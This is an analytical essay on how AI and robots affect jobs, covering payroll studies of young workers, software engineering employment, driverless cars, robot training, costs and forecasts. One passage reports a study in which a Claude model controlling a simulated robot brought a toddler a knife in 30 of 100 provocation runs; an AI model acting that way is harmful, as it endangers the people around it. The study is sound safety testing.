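Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for effects on employment in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

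| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | About −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | About +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | About +4% |
| All ages and occupations | About +6% |

Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was at 89% of its 2022 level. If it had kept pace with employment of other young workers, it would have been at 110%, so it was 19% lower than it would have been. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and other occupations, and the drop was at least as large where exposure was highest, so departures do not explain the gap. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups.

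The pattern extends beyond programmers and barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations. It is strongest in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data, people hand whole tasks to Claude. There is no similar decline in occupations where people mostly work with Claude's help. One explanation is that AI can more easily replace knowledge from courses and manuals, which is most of what new graduates offer, than knowledge gained on the job.

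Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the fall. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, but the difference is about 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Part of the gap may reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

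Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT was released. About 13 points of the roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed those early gains. The decline then continued for more than three years, which a return to normal would not explain.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. It was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records for a similar period. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

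Other researchers have found little or no effect. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had not changed measurably since ChatGPT's release, and their method should detect a change of about one percentage point. They also cite Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, who found unremarkable changes in the country's mix of occupations.

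These findings can be consistent with the payroll study, because unemployment figures are a poor measure of a fall in entry-level hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation to record, and may go back to university or take other work. Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at hiring directly and found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14% relative to 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant.

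In May 2026 Altman said that fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than expected. Even if AI caused all of the 19% shortfall in the payroll data, that would be well below the 50% loss that Amodei thought possible, though the period he gave has more than three years left.

### Software engineers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million jobs for software developers and testers in 2024 and projected 15% growth over the following decade. It counted about 120,000 jobs for computer programmers, the occupation at the top of Anthropic's list, and projected a decline. In these statistics, a programmer mainly writes code to someone else's design, while a developer also helps decide what the software should do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programming jobs were shrinking long before AI could write code. They also cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that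 employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate excludes self-employed people.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, like earlier technologies, divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and coding the program, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for failures. AI has greatly reduced the work in the middle layer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing the other two, because someone has to understand what users and the business need, and customers want a person to be accountable.

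Narayanan and Kapoor argue that writing code was never most of the job. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. In a more recent study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, coding agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect demand for software to grow as it gets cheaper, since almost every kind of office work can use more of it.

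Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of companies that blame AI for redundancies. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic and it was under heavy financial pressure. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers to declare on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may have reasons not to declare automation, and layoff counts miss a fall in hiring, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's effect appears.

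Their argument explains why companies will still need engineers, but it is weaker on how many. If each engineer can release 30% more software, a company that wants the same amount as before needs about 23% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.3). Engineering employment grows only if demand for software grows faster than productivity. Demand has done so for most of the history of computing, but the three-layer model doesn't guarantee that this will continue.

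The outer layers may also be less secure than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They put testing and verification in the delivery layer, but METR lists repeated debugging of a complex system as typical of the long tasks in its tests, and models are quickly getting better at those. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on AI's abilities are not why the outer layers have resisted it, yet one of their reasons for keeping people in charge of delivery is that today's AI is too unreliable. They also argue that laws and norms can keep people accountable even if AI becomes reliable. That could work, but it depends on having such rules, and they chose this sector partly because it has so few.

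METR's study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic provides some evidence against a fixed human bottleneck. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Such a large effect would be surprising if human decisions strictly limited the pace of technical work. But the result concerns one unusual company's progress on its models, so it is weak evidence about how many engineers an ordinary firm needs. Narayanan and Kapoor can also cite the fact that METR's staff could not use any of the evaluations that models designed for them. Their account predicts that finished software will keep growing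 much more slowly than code as models improve, so later versions of the GitHub study could test it.

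## Physical work, 2013 to 2026: why robots were expected later

AI took on more and more of programmers' work but changed the work of roofers, cleaners and mechanics very little. Frey and Osborne had ranked many such jobs among the most likely to be automated, even though they wrote that engineers were unlikely to fully solve robot perception and manipulation within a decade or two. Their model gave roofers a 90% probability of computerisation, although roofers handle awkward materials on slopes that differ from house to house.

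### Dexterity in the 2013 ranking

The paper's averages for two of its nine O*NET ratings help to explain the roofers' score.

| Average rating | Low-risk occupations | High-risk occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 32 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |

In theory, safe jobs should have had higher ratings for both originality and dexterity, but this was true only of originality. Dexterity ratings were higher in the jobs at risk. A roofer, for example, needs a lot of dexterity but little originality or persuasion, and the fitted model classed jobs with that profile as at risk.

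The averages don't show how dexterity affected the classifier's estimate for each job. Many low-risk jobs are desk jobs that need hardly any dexterity, so a need for it might still have made one manual job look safer than another. But the O*NET scale was a poor measure of what is difficult for robots, because it rates how skilled a person has to be. Most people can pick an orange out of a crate without bruising it, so the scale rates that ability low, although Moravec's argument implies that such common skills are the hardest to copy.

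### Driving as a test of the forecasts

Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of computerisation and wrote that truck driving would soon be automated. Two companies then promised far more than they delivered. In March 2018 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguars within about two years of the start of production, enough for a million trips a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

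Waymo did open fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its service has grown quickly recently. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state regulator's data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, though its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. The fleet has about 4,000 cars. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, the fleet size it had planned for the early 2020s.

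Waymo adds 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it drives less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Driverless trucks started later. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

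The 2013 forecast of technical feasibility therefore holds up fairly well for taxis, at least in cities that a company has prepared for, but it was far too early as a guide to when drivers would lose their work. Driverless taxis may now be affecting drivers' work locally. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Gridwise indicating that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate Waymo's effect from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

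Driving is also an unusual kind of physical work, because the driver uses only a steering wheel and two pedals and has to keep the car from hitting anything. Progress in self-driving cars is therefore weak evidence about jobs such as roofing, where workers handle tools and materials all day.

### Why robots learned more slowly than language models

Language models could learn from the large amount of text people had already written, but nobody has recorded human movement on that scale. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard the fingers press. Robotics companies therefore often collect examples by having people steer a robot through a task, which takes at least as long as doing it by hand.

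Robot practice is also slow. A company can run thousands of copies of a program at once, but a robot attempts its task in real time, someone has to put the objects back afterwards, and a bad attempt may break something. Simulation avoids some of these problems. In one comparison of training methods, the Toyota Research Institute used 47,000 simulated attempts and 1,800 real ones, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) published by Epoch AI. But if the simulator gets friction or the stretch of a fabric slightly wrong, the robot may learn movements that fail with real objects.

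Every additional robot worker adds hardware costs. Millions of people can start using a new language model within days, but each additional warehouse needs its own robot. Rivière and Denain put the price of Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from shipping containers, at $300,000 to $500,000.

Reliability is another obstacle. If a household job has 20 steps and one failure spoils it, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% a step, it finishes only 36% of the time. A programmer can discard a model's bad code before anyone runs it, but a robot that drops a plate can't undo the damage. Factories and warehouses reduce the problem by arranging everything around the machine. That is harder to do in homes, because few people would rebuild their kitchen for a robot, and on building sites, because they change every day.

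### What newer robots can do

Robotics companies increasingly train one large model on broad data, such as images, text and recordings from many robots, and then adapt it to a task, an approach that had already worked for language. In the Toyota comparison, the adapted general model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every test. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a general model.

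Their review, from February 2026, covers only robots that act without human control, and it distinguishes commercial use from demonstrations.

| Task | What robots could do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliability, by roboticists' estimates | Commercial use |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% accuracy for an hour, four times slower than a worker | Works in the laboratory |
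| Unlock a door with a key | Five times slower than a person, on locks the robot had probably trained on | Severe limits in the laboratory |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Position planks while a person drives the screws | Early research |

Robots are slow, but this is less of a problem because they can work 20 hours a day. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. Most demonstrations don't test transfer, but models from the company Physical Intelligence have folded laundry and tidied in unfamiliar homes. These are the household chores closest to commercial use. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to be able to fold laundry by about 2022.

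Later in 2026 general-purpose models began to do well at controlling robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI's Astra, which was not built for robotics, beat the best specialised models at manipulation. In the paper's own experiments, Claude models nearly always chose a safe action when given written descriptions of everyday situations. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this figure does not indicate how often such errors would happen in everyday use. The experiments still suggest that a model can show good judgement in text but act less well on what a camera shows.

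### Anthropic's estimate of what robots can do

The most detailed estimate for physical work is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published on September 30. It defines robots as autonomous machines that sense and act, and rates how well today's robots can do about 19,000 tasks in some 900 American occupations. The ratings distinguish three kinds of setting, according to the Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). Robots can do some tasks only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines. They can do others in fairly orderly places like warehouses, and a few even in unpredictable places like public roads. Anthropic then weighted the tasks by the time workers spend on them and the number of people in each occupation.

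Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work, or 34% of all hours, though mostly only in limited settings. The 34% includes tasks such as fastening a part while lying under a car, as a mechanic does, because a robot can fasten a part on an assembly line. It is therefore closer to an upper bound on feasibility than to a forecast.

Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to automation, but nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even under tightly controlled conditions. Frey and Osborne described a similar order in 2013, putting transport and logistics in the first wave and expecting repair work to be automated later.

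Workers exposed to robots also match the 2013 forecast. They are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, whereas exposure to language models tends to rise with pay and schooling. About 80% of job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to robots, language models or both. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack.

Anthropic also checked the index against 50 years of history and found that jobs more exposed to robots had larger falls in wages and employment than other jobs. This is some reason to take exposure seriously, though trade and the decline of manufacturing also affected many of the same occupations.

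### The price of a robot's work

Robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks. Anthropic calculates that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past.

Those two figures imply a target price of about 30% of what a robot costs now, which is where 40 years of 3% falls would take it (0.97^40). The date is very sensitive to the rate, since prices falling by 10% a year would reach the target in about 12 years, and by 20% a year in five or six. These calculations assume that wages, robots' abilities and the target price stay fixed.

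A past trend may be a poor guide if humanoid robots become a mass-market product. On October 21, 2026, Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. Palihapitiya (2026) points out in *Physical AI* that at full capacity the line would need less than three days to match global 2025 sales of full-size humanoids. The line may not reach that capacity, however, and Musk's robotaxi forecast is a reason to wait for deliveries before assuming it will.

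RethinkX, a group that forecasts rapid disruption by robots, puts the cost of robot labour at about 25 cents an hour, assuming a robot that costs $10,000 and works 22 hours a day for five years, or roughly 40,000 hours. Even if the robot took four times as long as a person, replacing an hour of human work would cost only about a dollar, before electricity and maintenance. The estimate also assumes that the robot could do a whole job, all day, without help, which is more doubtful.

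Robots can weld, for example, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. In Anthropic's analysis, automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete on cost, and there they can do 97% of the work. This may be why 최 reports that a further 20% fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share only to 0.8%. Robots that could do the remaining tasks in a job might change the economics more than cheaper robots would.

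### How soon robots might follow

Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has given people false comfort about this. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold.

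He adds that computer vision used to be a standard example of something hard for machines, until deep learning transformed it around 2012. The main ideas had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but researchers lacked suitable chips. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough that people would not have foreseen from its slow progress so far.

His point about selection is a good argument against treating the paradox as a general law. It applies less to forecasts about jobs, because AI researchers did not choose the tasks that people are paid to do. Anthropic's ratings are closer to a proper test, and the results are mixed. Robots can do most physical tasks in some settings, which the paradox would not predict, but they do poorly in cluttered, changing places where people manage easily.

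Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave a more specific reason to expect delay in a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". He criticised companies that hope to teach humanoids with videos of people at work, because video does not record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them constantly when they handle things. Engineers have no established way to record this information or to build robot hands that can use it. If Brooks is right, more video and larger models will not be enough to make humanoids dexterous.

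Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, expect the opposite once AI has automated mental work. In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), they describe AI first directing human workers and then running factories staffed by robots, with production growing faster and faster. The case for this needs four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all mental work, including that of robotics engineers.
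2. What mainly keeps robots out of most jobs is a shortage of good designs and control software, which more mental work can supply.
3. Manufacturers can then produce robots in very large numbers, and the cost of each falls as output grows.
4. Robots take over the making of robots and factories, so that every increase in their number speeds up the next.

An Anthropic experiment, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), offers some support for the premise about software. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not even connect to a robot dog without human help. Less than a year later, Opus 4.7 worked alone and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks the human participants had completed. But the newer models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely, and Anthropic notes that no task required them to develop the low-level control of the robot's movements.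 Brooks's objection is about that kind of control. AI engineers might design the missing touch sensors, but they would still have to build hands and test them on real objects in real time.

Narayanan's doubts apply to the premises about manufacturing. He notes that factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity because the supporting infrastructure did not exist, and that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Hadshar and Davidson can reply that tireless AI managers would reorganise production faster than people did. No company has yet shown robots building robots without a large human workforce, so this part of the case rests mostly on reasoning about growth.

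The argument requires a large change from the past pace of progress. According to Anthropic, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not. Even in limited settings, they would need until about 2060 at that rate to become able to do half of the work they cannot do now.
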